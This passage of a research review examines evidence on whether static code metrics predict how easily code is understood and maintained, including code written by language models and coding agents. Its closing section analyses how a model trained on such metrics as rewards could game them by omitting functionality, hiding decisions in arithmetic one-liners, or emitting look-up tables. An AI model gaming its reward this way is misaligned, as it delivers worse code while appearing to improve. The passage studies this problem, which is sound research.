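Even these results may be too favourable to static metrics. The models for five of the six outcomes included the reader's Java experience, which can't be computed from code. The researchers also predicted each evaluation with a model trained on all the others, including about eight of the same method. A model could partly learn which methods were hard without learning what makes code hard, so it might do worse on a method that nobody had read yet.

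### Cognitive Complexity and reading time

The 121 metrics didn't include SonarSource's Cognitive Complexity. Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner tested it in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020), using data from ten earlier experiments with about 24,000 evaluations of 427 code snippets. They calculated its correlation with each outcome in each experiment, then averaged the correlations.

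| Outcome | Experiments | Snippets | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Ratings (higher means easier) | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Brain activity | 1 | 12 | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 |
| Time and errors combined | 6 | 269 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |

People took longer to read code with higher Cognitive Complexity and rated it as harder, but they made only slightly more mistakes. They may have compensated by reading difficult code more carefully.

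The correlation of 0.54 is far higher than any Scalabrino and colleagues found, but much of the gap may come from how the studies calculated their correlations. Scalabrino and colleagues correlated metrics with individual evaluations, while Muñoz Barón and colleagues first averaged across all the readers of each snippet, which cancels much of the difference between fast and slow readers. If the code accounted for 20% of the variation in individual reading times, a perfect measure of its difficulty would have a correlation of only 0.45 with individual times, but 0.83 with averages over nine readers. The studies also used different correlation coefficients. A value of 0.16 on the scale Scalabrino and colleagues used converts to about 0.25 on the other.

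Averages across readers are more relevant for judging generated code, because the goal is to identify which program most readers would find easier. Results from individual readers understate how useful metrics are for this.

The 0.54 has several other limits. Four of the ten experiments asked people to work out a program's output. Loops and branches make this slower almost by definition, but maintainers seldom trace a program by hand from start to finish. Only two experiments included any code with a Cognitive Complexity above 15, the point at which SonarQube reports a function as too complex, so we can't tell from the data whether 15 is a sensible limit. Muñoz Barón and colleagues also didn't control for size or test older metrics on the same data.

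Lavazza, Abualkishik and colleagues (2022) made the missing comparison in *An Empirical Evaluation of the “Cognitive Complexity” Measure*. Using the same ten experiments, they trained a separate model on each metric and compared the models' prediction errors. The table counts only differences that were at least small by the usual statistical labels.

| Older metric | Comparisons | No real difference | Cognitive Complexity better | Older metric better |
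|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | 29 | 23 | 4 | 2 |
| Lines of code | 29 | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| Halstead's calculated length | 17 | 8 | 3 | 6 |

Cognitive Complexity predicted understanding no better overall than a line count, and adding it to models that already used older metrics made almost no difference. This may be because a few traditional metrics are enough to estimate Cognitive Complexity fairly accurately, as Lavazza (2021) found in an earlier study of open-source Java projects, *An empirical study of the correlation of cognitive complexity-related code measures*.

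But the snippets were so small that the metrics could not differ much. Half of them had nine lines or fewer and a Cognitive Complexity of 2 or less. *An empirical study on software understandability and its dependence on code characteristics* (Lavazza, Morasca and Gatto, 2023) used longer code, averaging 34 lines and a Cognitive Complexity of 16.5. Three master's students repaired faulty methods from two open-source Java projects. The repairs were trivial, so the students spent nearly all their time understanding the code and finding the fault.

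Cyclomatic complexity predicted the repair times with an average error of 27%, against 31% for both Cognitive Complexity and lines of code. The researchers took this as evidence that code structure affects understanding, though not strongly enough for useful predictions. The metrics may have done almost no better than guessing the average time for every method. Repairs took 28 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of about 12. If the times followed a bell curve, guessing 28 minutes every time would give an average error of about 34%. The error from guessing may be lower than that, because one 77-minute repair inflates the standard deviation.

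### How much depends on the reader

Kapitsaki, Lavazza and colleagues repeated the repair experiment with seven bachelor's students and 28 methods in *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability* (2025). This time they found no correlation between any metric and repair time. The students differed much more in skill than the original three had. One method took one student 7 minutes and another 20, and for eight methods, all but one of the students who tried them failed. The researchers found similarly large differences between readers when they reanalyzed the data from Scalabrino and colleagues. They concluded that a developer's skill affects understanding much more than the code does.

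The original data don't support such a large gap. In the experiment by Scalabrino and colleagues, scores for correct answers varied only slightly more between developers reading the same method (a variance of 0.13) than between methods read by the same developer (0.12). Seven students with eight methods each are also too few to detect a moderate effect of the code. The replication shows that metrics can't predict how long a particular developer will need, but not that two programs for the same task are equally easy to read, because differences in skill largely cancel when the same people read both.

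Some researchers measure the reader directly. *GazePrinter* (2026) points out that cyclomatic and Cognitive Complexity give a piece of code the same score no matter who reads it or whether they have read it before. *NRevisit* (Hao, 2025) tracked the eyes of 35 programmers and counted how often they looked back at each region of the code. These counts correlated at 0.91 to 0.99 with mental effort estimated from electrical activity in the brain. No static code metric comes close to that correlation, but the method needs a person to read the code first, so it can't be used to score thousands of programs during training.

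### What brain scans add

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow to show which parts of the brain are working harder. In an early fMRI study, Peitek and colleagues found that readers concentrated more on code with higher Halstead scores and, unexpectedly, less on code with higher cyclomatic complexity. Lines of code had the weakest relationship with concentration. The study used only 12 snippets, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant.

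Peitek, Apel and colleagues (2021), in *Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics*, scanned 19 people and tested about 40 metrics. The metrics explained brain activity only to a limited degree. Longer text demanded more attention, and a larger vocabulary, meaning more distinct symbols, put more load on working memory. This offers a possible explanation for the slight advantage of Halstead's calculated length in the comparison with Cognitive Complexity, because despite its name it depends only on the numbers of distinct operators and operands. For n₁ distinct operators and n₂ distinct operands, it is

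n₁ log₂ n₁ + n₂ log₂ n₂

total_over, the Python function that adds up large numbers in a table, has seven of each, so its calculated length is 2 × 7 × 2.81 ≈ 39. Using the same variable in more places leaves this figure unchanged, while introducing a new one raises it. The advantage was small and came from only 17 comparisons, so it is a reason to study vocabulary further but not yet a reason to reward models for reducing it.

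*On the accuracy of code complexity metrics*, another neuroscience study, found that cyclomatic complexity and SonarSource's metric often did not rise steadily with the complexity programmers perceived. Code that scores 20 may therefore not feel harder than code that scores 15, even if higher-scoring code is harder on average.

### Readability models

Some researchers fit a metric's weights to people's ratings instead of choosing them by hand. In *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*, Buse and Weimer (2010) asked 120 students to rate 100 Java snippets from 1 to 5. They then trained a model to separate more readable from less readable snippets using features such as line length, blank lines, and numbers of identifiers and parentheses. The model separated them fairly well, but each snippet had only three simple statements.

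Posnett, Hindle and Devanbu (2011), in *A Simpler Model of Software Readability*, did better on the same ratings with only three features:

z = 8.87 − 0.033V + 0.40L − 1.5H

probability of being readable = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

V is Halstead volume, L is the number of lines, and H is entropy, which measures how varied the snippet's symbols are. The first two measure size. A snippet with a volume of 200, 7 lines and an entropy of 4 has a 28% probability of being readable. If the volume and the number of lines both double while entropy stays the same, the probability falls below 1%, although 14 lines is still a short function. Like Buse and Weimer's score, the formula therefore gives little information about which of two ordinary methods is easier to read.

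Spreading the original snippet over 11 lines instead of 7, without changing its content, raises the probability from 28% to 66%. Some extra space probably helps readers, and it may be a good sign among such short snippets, but a program could get this increase from line breaks alone.

Later models added visual features, such as alignment, and features based on the words in names and comments. These features improved predictions of people's ratings, but not necessarily of their understanding. One word-based feature, textual coherence, is meant to be higher for code that deals with a single topic. In the experiment by Scalabrino and colleagues, people answered slightly fewer questions correctly about methods with higher coherence (a correlation of −0.16).

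Comments show a similar gap between ratings and understanding. In an experiment by Börstler and Paech with 104 students, comments changed how readable the code seemed but not how accurately students filled in its missing parts. Ribeiro and colleagues later found signs that comments helped novices but not experienced developers, some of whom didn't read them because "comments cannot be trusted". A readability score that rises with every comment may therefore predict ratings without predicting understanding.

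All these models learned from human-written code, so their scores for AI-written code need separate testing. Language models can also rate readability, but Kadam (2026) warns in *Beyond Passing Tests* that a length-related bias distorts their judgments. Another approach uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts each part of the code. Earlier work had linked spots with high perplexity to places that confuse developers, but *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026) found that a snippet's average perplexity did not match how well people understood it. Averaging may hide a single confusing line among many ordinary ones.

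### A nesting experiment confounded by length

Experiments that deliberately change the code should give clearer answers than correlations. *An Empirical Study Assessing Source Code Readability in Comprehension* (Johnson et al., 2019) tested the advice to minimise nesting in an online experiment with 275 participants and 32 Java methods, some of which followed the advice while others broke it. People read the less nested methods faster and felt more confident that they understood them. A second rule, avoiding do-while loops, made no significant difference.

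Chowdhury and colleagues later examined the published snippets and found that those that broke the rules were also much longer than those that followed them. The extra reading time could therefore have come from length instead of nesting. If people need four seconds per line, for example, a nested version with 22 lines will take 32 seconds longer to read than a flatter one with 14, even if nesting has no effect.

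To isolate the effect of nesting, researchers would need versions of equal length that do the same job, or enough versions of different lengths to estimate the effects of nesting and length separately. Recruiting more participants wouldn't solve the problem, and neither would assigning them to versions at random, which balances the readers but still leaves the nested methods longer.

The result can still be useful to a developer, because if the usual way of removing nesting also shortens code, readers benefit whichever change is responsible. Which change is responsible matters more when a metric guides a model, because the model may find a way to reduce nesting that doesn't shorten the code. It could move each inner block into a separate function, so that readers have to jump between functions to follow the same logic. We can't tell from the experiment whether they would still read faster.

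Nesting may well make code harder to understand, because readers have to remember more conditions at once. But nobody has shown that Cognitive Complexity's penalties match the difficulty people experience. An experiment by Ajami and colleagues with 220 professional developers suggests that some don't. Developers found for loops harder than if statements, although Cognitive Complexity gives both the same score at the same nesting level.

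### Names, length and compact code

The evidence on naming is clearer, because researchers can change names without changing anything else. Hofmeister and colleagues asked 72 professional C# developers to find defects in code whose variables were named with full words, abbreviations or single letters. Lavazza and colleagues report that full words improved the time needed to find a defect by 19%, while abbreviations were no better than single letters. The usual metrics would be the same for all three versions, as with the renamed variables in total_over.

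Measuring the length of names doesn't fill this gap, because a character count doesn't distinguish precise long names from cluttered ones. Scalabrino and colleagues found that developers were slightly less likely to say they understood methods containing longer names on average, with a correlation of −0.12. When the researchers interviewed five developers about the method that people had understood least, all five complained about missing comments and documentation. Some also criticised unclear names, too many parameters, and dependence on other code that was hard to follow.

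Code length is still a reasonable first guide to reading time. It is easy to measure, and more elaborate metrics have not consistently predicted reading time better. But longer code won't necessarily lead to more mistakes, because people can often compensate by reading more slowly.

Shortening code can also make it harder to understand. In C, the expression y = x++ copies x into y and then adds one to x, which would otherwise take two statements. Dolado and colleagues gave people equivalent C fragments with and without such hidden changes to variables, and found that they did significantly worse on the fragments with them. Gopstein and colleagues found other small patterns that regularly led people to misread code, and showed that removing them improved understanding. A model that learned to save lines with such patterns would improve its line count but make its code harder to read.

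## Whether the evidence holds for code written by AI

Nearly all the evidence on static metrics comes from code that people wrote for other people to maintain. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) points out that the usual ways of assessing software quality rest on assumptions about how people think, what mistakes they make and how they review each other's work. These assumptions may not hold for a language model.

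A correlation also depends on how much the metric varies. If a model writes only functions of 5 to 10 lines, length can't predict much about their faults, even if it predicts faults well across human-written functions of 5 to 500 lines. Models may also make different mistakes than people do. A programmer may lose track of a condition deep inside a long function, while a model may declare an unused parameter in a function of three lines. The next maintainer may also be an agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands by itself. An agent can read a long file in seconds, but its users pay for every token.

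### Smaller functions with different faults

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C, taken from about 34,000 GitHub repositories, with AI-written versions. Three models each wrote a version of every function from its signature and its docstring, the comment that describes what the function does. DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder covered all three languages. The third model was GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, for Python and Java, and gpt-oss-20B for C.

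| Mean per function | Python, human | Python, AI | Java, human | Java, AI | C, human | C, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 12.8 | 6.6 | 14.1 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 11.4 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Halstead volume | 611 | 274 | 602 | 297 | 1,030 | 400 |
| Maintainability Index | 60.6 | 68.5 | 59.8 | 66.7 | 52.1 | 62.2 |

The AI functions had about half as many lines as the human ones and 55% to 61% of their cyclomatic complexity. Their lengths also varied less, with a standard deviation about a third as large.

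AI code scores higher on the Maintainability Index in every language, but only because its functions are shorter. In Python the gap is 7.9 points, of which the difference in branching accounts for 0.2, and lines and Halstead volume for the rest. AI code in Python has more complexity per line, 0.38 against 0.32 for human code, but every complexity count starts at 1, which raises the ratio more for shorter functions. Without that 1, the figures are 0.22 for AI code and 0.24 for human code, so the two branch at nearly the same rate.

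Nobody checked whether the AI functions did the same job as the human ones. Improta and colleagues suspect that the models left out the handling of errors and unusual cases, and a docstring rarely describes everything the original function does. If a model omits the code that handles a missing file, its function is shorter and less complex, and it scores as more maintainable on the index. A judge that used the index to compare human and AI code would therefore give the incomplete function a higher score.

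The researchers then ran Pylint on the Python code, PMD on the Java code and Clang-Tidy on the C code, leaving out rules about style and documentation. In the human Python code, almost half of the findings came from one rule, which flags the use of class members marked as internal. Experienced programmers often use these on purpose. The models' typical fault was leaving arguments unused. Pylint found about 27,000 unused arguments in the human functions, 33,000 in GPT-3.5's, 112,000 in DeepSeek-Coder's and 213,000 in Qwen's.

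Simpler code wasn't always safer either. Semgrep, a security analyser, flagged 3.0% of the human Java samples, against 6.1% for Qwen, 8.2% for GPT-3.5 and 19.6% for DeepSeek-Coder. In C, however, the human code had 13,565 high-severity findings, mostly possible buffer overflows, while the models' code had between 5,941 and 11,491.

### Complexity after size control

Improta and colleagues checked whether complexity explained any of these findings by correlating each metric with the number of analyser findings, then repeating the calculation while controlling for code size. The table shows the results for Java code written by humans, where lines of code alone had a correlation of 0.55 with the number of findings.

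| Metric | Correlation with findings | With size control |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Nesting depth | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Halstead volume | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Maintainability Index | −0.51 | −0.01 |

The correlations fell about as sharply for GPT-3.5's Java and for human Python and C. Security findings were no easier to predict, as no metric's correlation with them exceeded 0.21 in either direction after controlling for size, for any author or language. The finding from human code that complexity adds little information once size is known therefore seems to hold for AI code too.

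The relationship reversed for DeepSeek-Coder. At equal length, its Python code with a better Maintainability Index had more warnings about how functions and classes were organised (a correlation of 0.49), and its Java code showed the same pattern (0.42). The model often wrote simple class skeletons with unused parts, which set off these warnings. Filtering its output by the index would have kept more of the flagged code.

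The correlation between unpredictability and findings also changed sign. The researchers replaced all names with placeholders, then measured how well a simple statistical model could guess each next symbol. In human code, less predictable samples had slightly more findings, with correlations of about 0.06. In Python from DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen, more predictable samples had more findings (−0.18 and −0.14), because both models kept repeating the same flawed boilerplate.

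All these results concern analyser findings, which are a poor substitute for observed failures. Some findings only restate a metric, such as PMD's warnings about high cyclomatic and Cognitive Complexity, which made up about 14% of the findings in human Java. In C, the number of parameters had a correlation of 0.56 with interface warnings in human code, but most of those warnings came from a check for adjacent parameters that a caller could easily swap, which a function with one parameter can't trigger. Habib and Pradel's test on known Java bugs showed that analysers also miss most real bugs. Complexity might still predict failures in AI code that no analyser reports.

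### Newer models write longer functions

Most of the models in the comparison were old by the time it appeared. To test newer ones, Improta and colleagues built CQBench, a set of 27,346 tasks chosen from the same data because the older models had done badly on them. A task qualified if the code from at least two models had three or more findings each, with at least one type of defect or weakness in common. Outputs less than a tenth the size of the human version didn't count.

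They tested Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 of these tasks. Its functions had 99% as many lines as the human versions in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C. Claude's code had 933 defect findings in total, against 947 for the human code. Its security was still worse, with Semgrep flagging 30.2% of Claude's functions and 22.7% of the human ones. High-severity findings in Python were five times as common in Claude's code (7.5% against 1.5%).

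The selection of tasks probably exaggerates how far the size gap has closed. Longer outputs have more findings, so the benchmark favours tasks on which even the older models wrote a lot. But the result is still a reason not to treat "AI code is short and simple" as a general fact. The test compared only how often findings occurred, so it doesn't show whether complexity predicts faults in newer models' code. Kadam found that maintainability improved with capability across thirteen current models, which is another reason not to rely on results from GPT-3.5.

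### Agents that extend their own code

A single function written from a docstring reveals little about what happens as a program grows. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages, called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files for text. Later stages require support for JavaScript and C++, search by code structure, automatic corrections, and finally support for three more languages. The agent starts each stage with only its earlier code and the new requirements. It never sees the tests and is not told how to organise the program.

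The researchers defined two metrics for the resulting code. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in its most complex functions. Each function gets a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has ten functions with 16 lines and a complexity of 4 each, and an eleventh with 100 lines and a complexity of 20. The small functions have a mass of 16 each and the large one has 200, so erosion is 200/360, or 56%. If an agent adds a feature with five decisions and 21 lines to the large function, erosion rises to 63%, but if it puts the feature in a new function, erosion falls to 52%.

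Agents mostly made the first choice. Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of attempts and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used a standard library to read its options. By the eighth and last stage, the function had 240 lines, and the agent had replaced the library with nearly identical branches for each of seven options.

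Duplication rose by 96%, but the density of wasteful patterns rose by only 0.3%, so a count of warnings per line would have shown little of this change.

| | Agents' code | 473 human Python repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |

The comparison with human code is less fair than the comparison between stages. For agents, each step adds a feature to a small, young program, while for human repositories, a step is the interval between two commits sampled from the history. Orlanski and colleagues also based some of the 137 patterns on wasteful code they had seen agents write, so the verbosity score is better at detecting wasteful code written by agents than by people. The erosion score doesn't have this bias in its patterns, and agents' code scored twice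 as high on it as human code.

These results are consistent with the finding that AI functions are short. A model can write a short function when asked for a single function, and still add every later feature to an existing one. A metric measured on the first version of a program may therefore be a poor guide to the tenth version.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

In real projects, people also review and reorganise what an agent writes. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 projects that had similar recent activity but had not visibly adopted it. Most of the adoptions, dated by the first commit of a Cursor configuration file, took place between August 2024 and March 2025.

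Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes in the two groups. If warnings grew by 50% in projects that adopted Cursor and by 15% in similar projects over the same months, the estimated effect is 1.50/1.15, an increase of about 30%. The method assumes that both groups would have changed the same way without Cursor. The groups followed similar paths before adoption, which makes the assumption more plausible but can't prove it.

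| Outcome | Estimated effect of adoption |
|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% (not significant) |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% |
| SonarQube warnings | +30.3% |
| Total Cognitive Complexity | +41.6% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (not significant) |

Projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but this gain in speed had disappeared after two months, while the extra warnings and complexity remained.

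Warnings and total complexity both increase as a project grows, so He and colleagues included lines of code in their model to estimate increases beyond what growth alone would produce. How well this works depends on whether the model correctly describes the relationship between size and complexity, and Cursor itself changes a project's size.

A more important result for the metrics' validity is that projects that accumulated more warnings and complexity later added code more slowly. This held under a method designed to separate cause from effect in both directions, and it is some of the only evidence that static metrics predict a practical consequence in AI-assisted projects. But lines added are an ambiguous measure of progress, because an agent that copies the same block five times adds more lines than a team that spends a month removing duplicated code. The configuration file also shows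 only that someone in the project tried Cursor, and projects in the comparison group may have used other AI tools.

### Measuring maintainability with a later change

Researchers can avoid relying on static metrics if they change a program and measure how hard the change was. Wang, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *MaintainCoder*, define maintainability as the total effort of all future changes, with later changes counting for less. Nobody can observe that total, so they estimate it from a sample of single changes:

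M(C₀) ≈ (1/N) × [M(C₀ → C₁) + … + M(C₀ → C_N)]

C₀ is the original program, C₁ to C_N are versions that each meet one new requirement, and M(C₀ → C₁) is the effort needed to change C₀ into C₁.

Their benchmark, MaintainBench, applies this to more than 500 Python tasks derived from five existing sets of programming problems. There are four kinds of new requirement. For total_over, the function that adds up large numbers in a table, the new requirement might be a second function that calls it on several tables, an extra input parameter, a dictionary instead of a list of rows, or a specific error when a cell contains text. GPT-4o drafted the new problems, solutions and tests, and the researchers corrected them. A program does well if a model can adapt it to pass the new tests without changing much of the code.

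Wang and colleagues report that static metrics did not reflect the effort of these changes and even contradicted each other, while their own measures were consistent. For example, a developer might split a 40-line function with a complexity of 12 into four functions, and the extra definitions might bring the file to 60 lines and raise its Halstead volume by half. Average complexity would fall from 12 to 3.75, but the Maintainability Index of the whole file would drop by about 5.5 points on the 0 to 100 scale. The split improves the first score and worsens the second, and neither score depends on whether the next change will be easier.

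Change-based tests also have weaknesses. The amount of edited code is only a rough guide to effort, and the result depends on which changes the researchers choose. Wang and colleagues designed the benchmark alongside MaintainCoder, a system of cooperating agents that plans a program's classes before writing it. MaintainCoder scored over 60% better than other methods on some of the new measures, but a benchmark from another team would be a more convincing test. A single change also can't reveal the gradual decline that appears in SlopCodeBench.

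SWE-CI, a 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, uses longer sequences of changes, taken from the histories of public projects that use continuous integration (automatically testing every change). Orlanski and colleagues object that agents in such benchmarks begin with code that people designed, so they never have to build on their own early decisions. The projects may also have been in the models' training data. SWE-CI is therefore better suited to comparing how well agents maintain existing code than to measuring how maintainable their own code is.

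### When the maintainer is an agent

If agents do most of the later work, a useful metric should predict whether they succeed and how much that work costs. SlopCodeBench can test this directly because the agent must build on the code from the previous stage each time. Orlanski and colleagues correlated several metrics with the share of tests the agent passed at the next stage and with the cost of that stage.

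| Metric of the existing code | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | −0.21 | 0.50 |
| Highest cyclomatic complexity | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| Average cyclomatic complexity | −0.05 | 0.22 |
| Wasteful patterns per line | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| Share of duplicated code | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| Structural erosion | −0.02 | 0.17 |

The line count was again the best predictor. Erosion, which the researchers designed for this kind of code, was almost useless for predicting whether the next stage would succeed. Trying nine versions with different thresholds and weights for length made little difference. The result for line count partly reflects timing, because programs get longer as a problem progresses and the average cost of a stage more than doubled from start to finish. Length and cost would therefore rise together even if length had no effect on cost.

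An experiment with prompts supports the same conclusion. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of wasteful habits, average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But the share of stages at which its program passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. This shows that both metrics can improve greatly without any benefit to the agent that has to continue the work. It doesn't show that cleaner code is harder to extend, because the prompt may have distracted the model from the requirements.

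Code Health, CodeScene's score from 1 to 10, has somewhat better support. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 5,000 Python solutions to competitive programming problems. Half were "healthy", with a score of at least 9, and half scored lower. Models refactored each program, improving its structure without changing what it does, and the researchers then ran the original tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code, an agent that uses the same model, refactored only a sample of 1,000.

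| Model or agent | Broke healthy code | Broke unhealthy code | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 53.5% | 62.8% | Yes |
| Gemma | 44.3% | 59.4% | Yes |
| GLM | 39.9% | 50.0% | Yes |
| gpt-oss | 35.9% | 47.0% | Yes |
| Qwen | 19.3% | 27.8% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% | No |
| Claude Code | 3.8% | 5.2% | No |

The five medium-sized models all broke unhealthy code more often than healthy code, and the association remained when the researchers controlled for length. But the Code Health score was of little use for predicting individual failures. Predictive models that combined it with length and perplexity had an AUC of about 0.55, where guessing gives 0.50. Code Health contributed more to these predictions than length did, but the researchers had included only programs of 60 to 120 lines, which limited how much length could contribute.

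The results for the two Claude systems are harder to interpret. With only 1,000 programs, the data are compatible with Sonnet breaking unhealthy code anywhere from slightly less often than healthy code to 7 percentage points more often. Claude Code mostly renamed variables and tidied the layout, which rarely breaks anything. Unhealthy code may also have more to fix, which gives a model more chances to make mistakes. The score could then predict how much code a model will change, and only indirectly how hard the code is to work with. Two of the researchers work at CodeScene.

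Later evidence suggests that agents still have trouble with low-scoring code when asked for deeper changes. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) compares a basic refactoring prompt with one that uses Code Health to guide the agent. For code with a starting score of 9, guidance raised the rate of effective refactorings by 26 to 34 percentage points. At a score of 5, it raised the rate by 1 point in C++ but lowered it by 8 in Java and 25 in Python, because the guided agents attempted larger changes and broke more programs. These figures are estimates from a statistical model, and the exact score at which guidance stops helping is uncertain, but guidance helped less at lower scores in all three languages.

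The score also predicts how many tokens an agent uses to review code. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 465 sets of changes that agents had proposed to existing projects, and the researchers registered their analysis plan in advance. Agents used more tokens on every pass when the code had a low score. In this sample, the extra tokens were associated with large files whose parts were largely unrelated. A large file takes more tokens to read whatever its quality, so file size may again explain much of the effect. Splitting such a file would save tokens only if the agent could then skip some of the pieces.

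## Why a metric that predicts trouble can fail as a training target

Agents use more tokens on large files, but that doesn't establish that splitting the files would reduce token use. Most of the evidence on static metrics has the same limitation when applied to training, because studies of defects, maintenance and understanding measure code as its authors left it, while a training target changes how a model writes the code. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem, now known as Goodhart's law, in 1975. *Embedded Agency* (2019) reports his observation that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds (causal, regressional, extremal and adversarial), and static code metrics are exposed to all of them.

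### Association and cause

El Emam and colleagues distinguished using a metric to find risky modules early from using it to set design guidelines, such as a maximum level of coupling. In a footnote to their 1999 paper, they point out that a guideline requires evidence of a causal relationship, not just an association. A reward works like a guideline that training applies to every answer, so it needs the same evidence.

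A difficult requirement can lead a programmer to write many branches and make many mistakes, so a reviewer can use the number of branches to find the mistakes. But rewriting the code with fewer branches doesn't make the requirement any easier. This is causal Goodhart, where acting on a metric breaks its link with the goal. In the simplest version, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, someone changes only the number, like a teacher who alters students' grades. Adding empty comments to raise the Maintainability Index has the same effect.

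*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a language model trained to write longer answers. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but the model may only add words. Static metrics carry the opposite risk. Shorter programs may have fewer faults because they do less, so a model trained to write them may just leave out functionality.

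Controlling for code size removes only one possible common cause. The code's purpose, deadlines and the programmer's experience can also affect both a metric and the outcome. Experiments can rule these out, but some of the clearest experimental evidence is about full-word variable names, which none of the usual metrics measures.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Most validation studies of code metrics compare modules that do different jobs. GRPO, a training method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, compares answers to the same prompt, so anything those answers share, including the difficulty of the task, cancels out. A metric used as a GRPO reward therefore has to distinguish better answers from worse ones on the same task, and a study of different modules can't show that it does.

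The following invented example has three programs for each of two tasks. The last column gives each program's GRPO advantage if the reward depends only on having lower complexity.

| Task | Cyclomatic complexity | Inputs handled wrongly | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up a column | 2 | 2 | 1.22 |
| Add up a column | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Add up a column | 4 | 0 | −1.22 |
| Read a date | 10 | 8 | 1.22 |
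| Read a date | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Read a date | 14 | 4 | −1.22 |

Across all six programs, complexity has a correlation of 0.73 with errors, so it would count as a good predictor in a validation study. Within each task the correlation is −1, because the more complex programs have extra branches that handle unusual inputs. Rewarding low complexity in training would therefore make the program with the most errors more likely for each task.

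Manheim and Garrabrant describe a milder version, in which a shared cause determines both the metric and the goal, apart from random noise. When that cause is held constant, the metric and the goal are uncorrelated. A prompt holds it constant by fixing the task. The remaining problem is regressional Goodhart: selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise, and within a task the metric may be nearly all noise.

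Hardly any studies have tested whether code metrics predict correctness among programs written for the same task. The largest, *Correlations between Internal Software Metrics and Software Dependability* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2007), used 71,917 C and C++ programs that people had submitted to the Online Judge, a programming competition website. The programs covered 59 problems, with 111 to 11,495 programs per problem. The study compared lines of code, number of comments, Halstead volume and cyclomatic complexity with the number of defects and the probability of failing on a given input. Among programs for the same problem, none of the four metrics correlated with either outcome, and none could separate correct programs from incorrect ones.

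The result is unusually relevant because these programs resemble the short, tested problems on which developers often train code models. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008), a doctoral thesis based on the same collection, suggests that requiring programmers to keep these metrics within set bounds may not make programs more dependable. But the programs were only tens to hundreds of lines long, and students probably wrote most of them. The study also measured failures, not maintenance effort, so a metric that was useless for finding faults could still identify which version is easier to change.

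The closest evidence on maintenance is the experiment by Sjøberg and colleagues, which used four systems built to the same requirements. Four systems are far too few to validate a reward.

*Benchmarking the Titans* (2026), a study of .NET code written by language models, found that correctness was barely correlated with any structural measure across 340 results (all correlations were between −0.18 and 0.18). Correctness also had a correlation of only 0.075 with a composite quality score, even though it was one of the score's five components. These figures pool all the results, so they don't show how well the metrics track correctness within a single task, but they suggest that a structural score can't replace tests.

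### Code unlike the code in the studies

Training can also produce kinds of code that were rare when researchers validated the metric. This is extremal Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant divide into two forms. In the first, a simple rule fits the observed range but fails beyond it. For example, finding that 20-line functions cause less trouble than 100-line ones doesn't show that 2-line functions are better still. In the second, the relationship itself changes once the metric passes some point.

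Low complexity in human code often means that the code has little to decide. In code from a model trained to lower complexity, it may mean that the decisions are somewhere the metric doesn't count. In total_over, the function that adds up large numbers in a table, a model could replace the if and the addition with one line:

```python
total += cell * (cell > limit)
```

Python treats a true comparison as 1 and a false one as 0, so for ordinary numbers the result is the same. Cyclomatic complexity falls from 4 to 3, Cognitive Complexity from 6 to 3, and lines of code from 7 to 6. The function still makes the same decision about every cell, but a reader now has to infer that decision from a multiplication.

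Van der Meulen and Revilla also excluded programs that consist of a look-up table. A table of stored answers needs almost no branches, so training for low complexity would favour a kind of program that the study did not cover.

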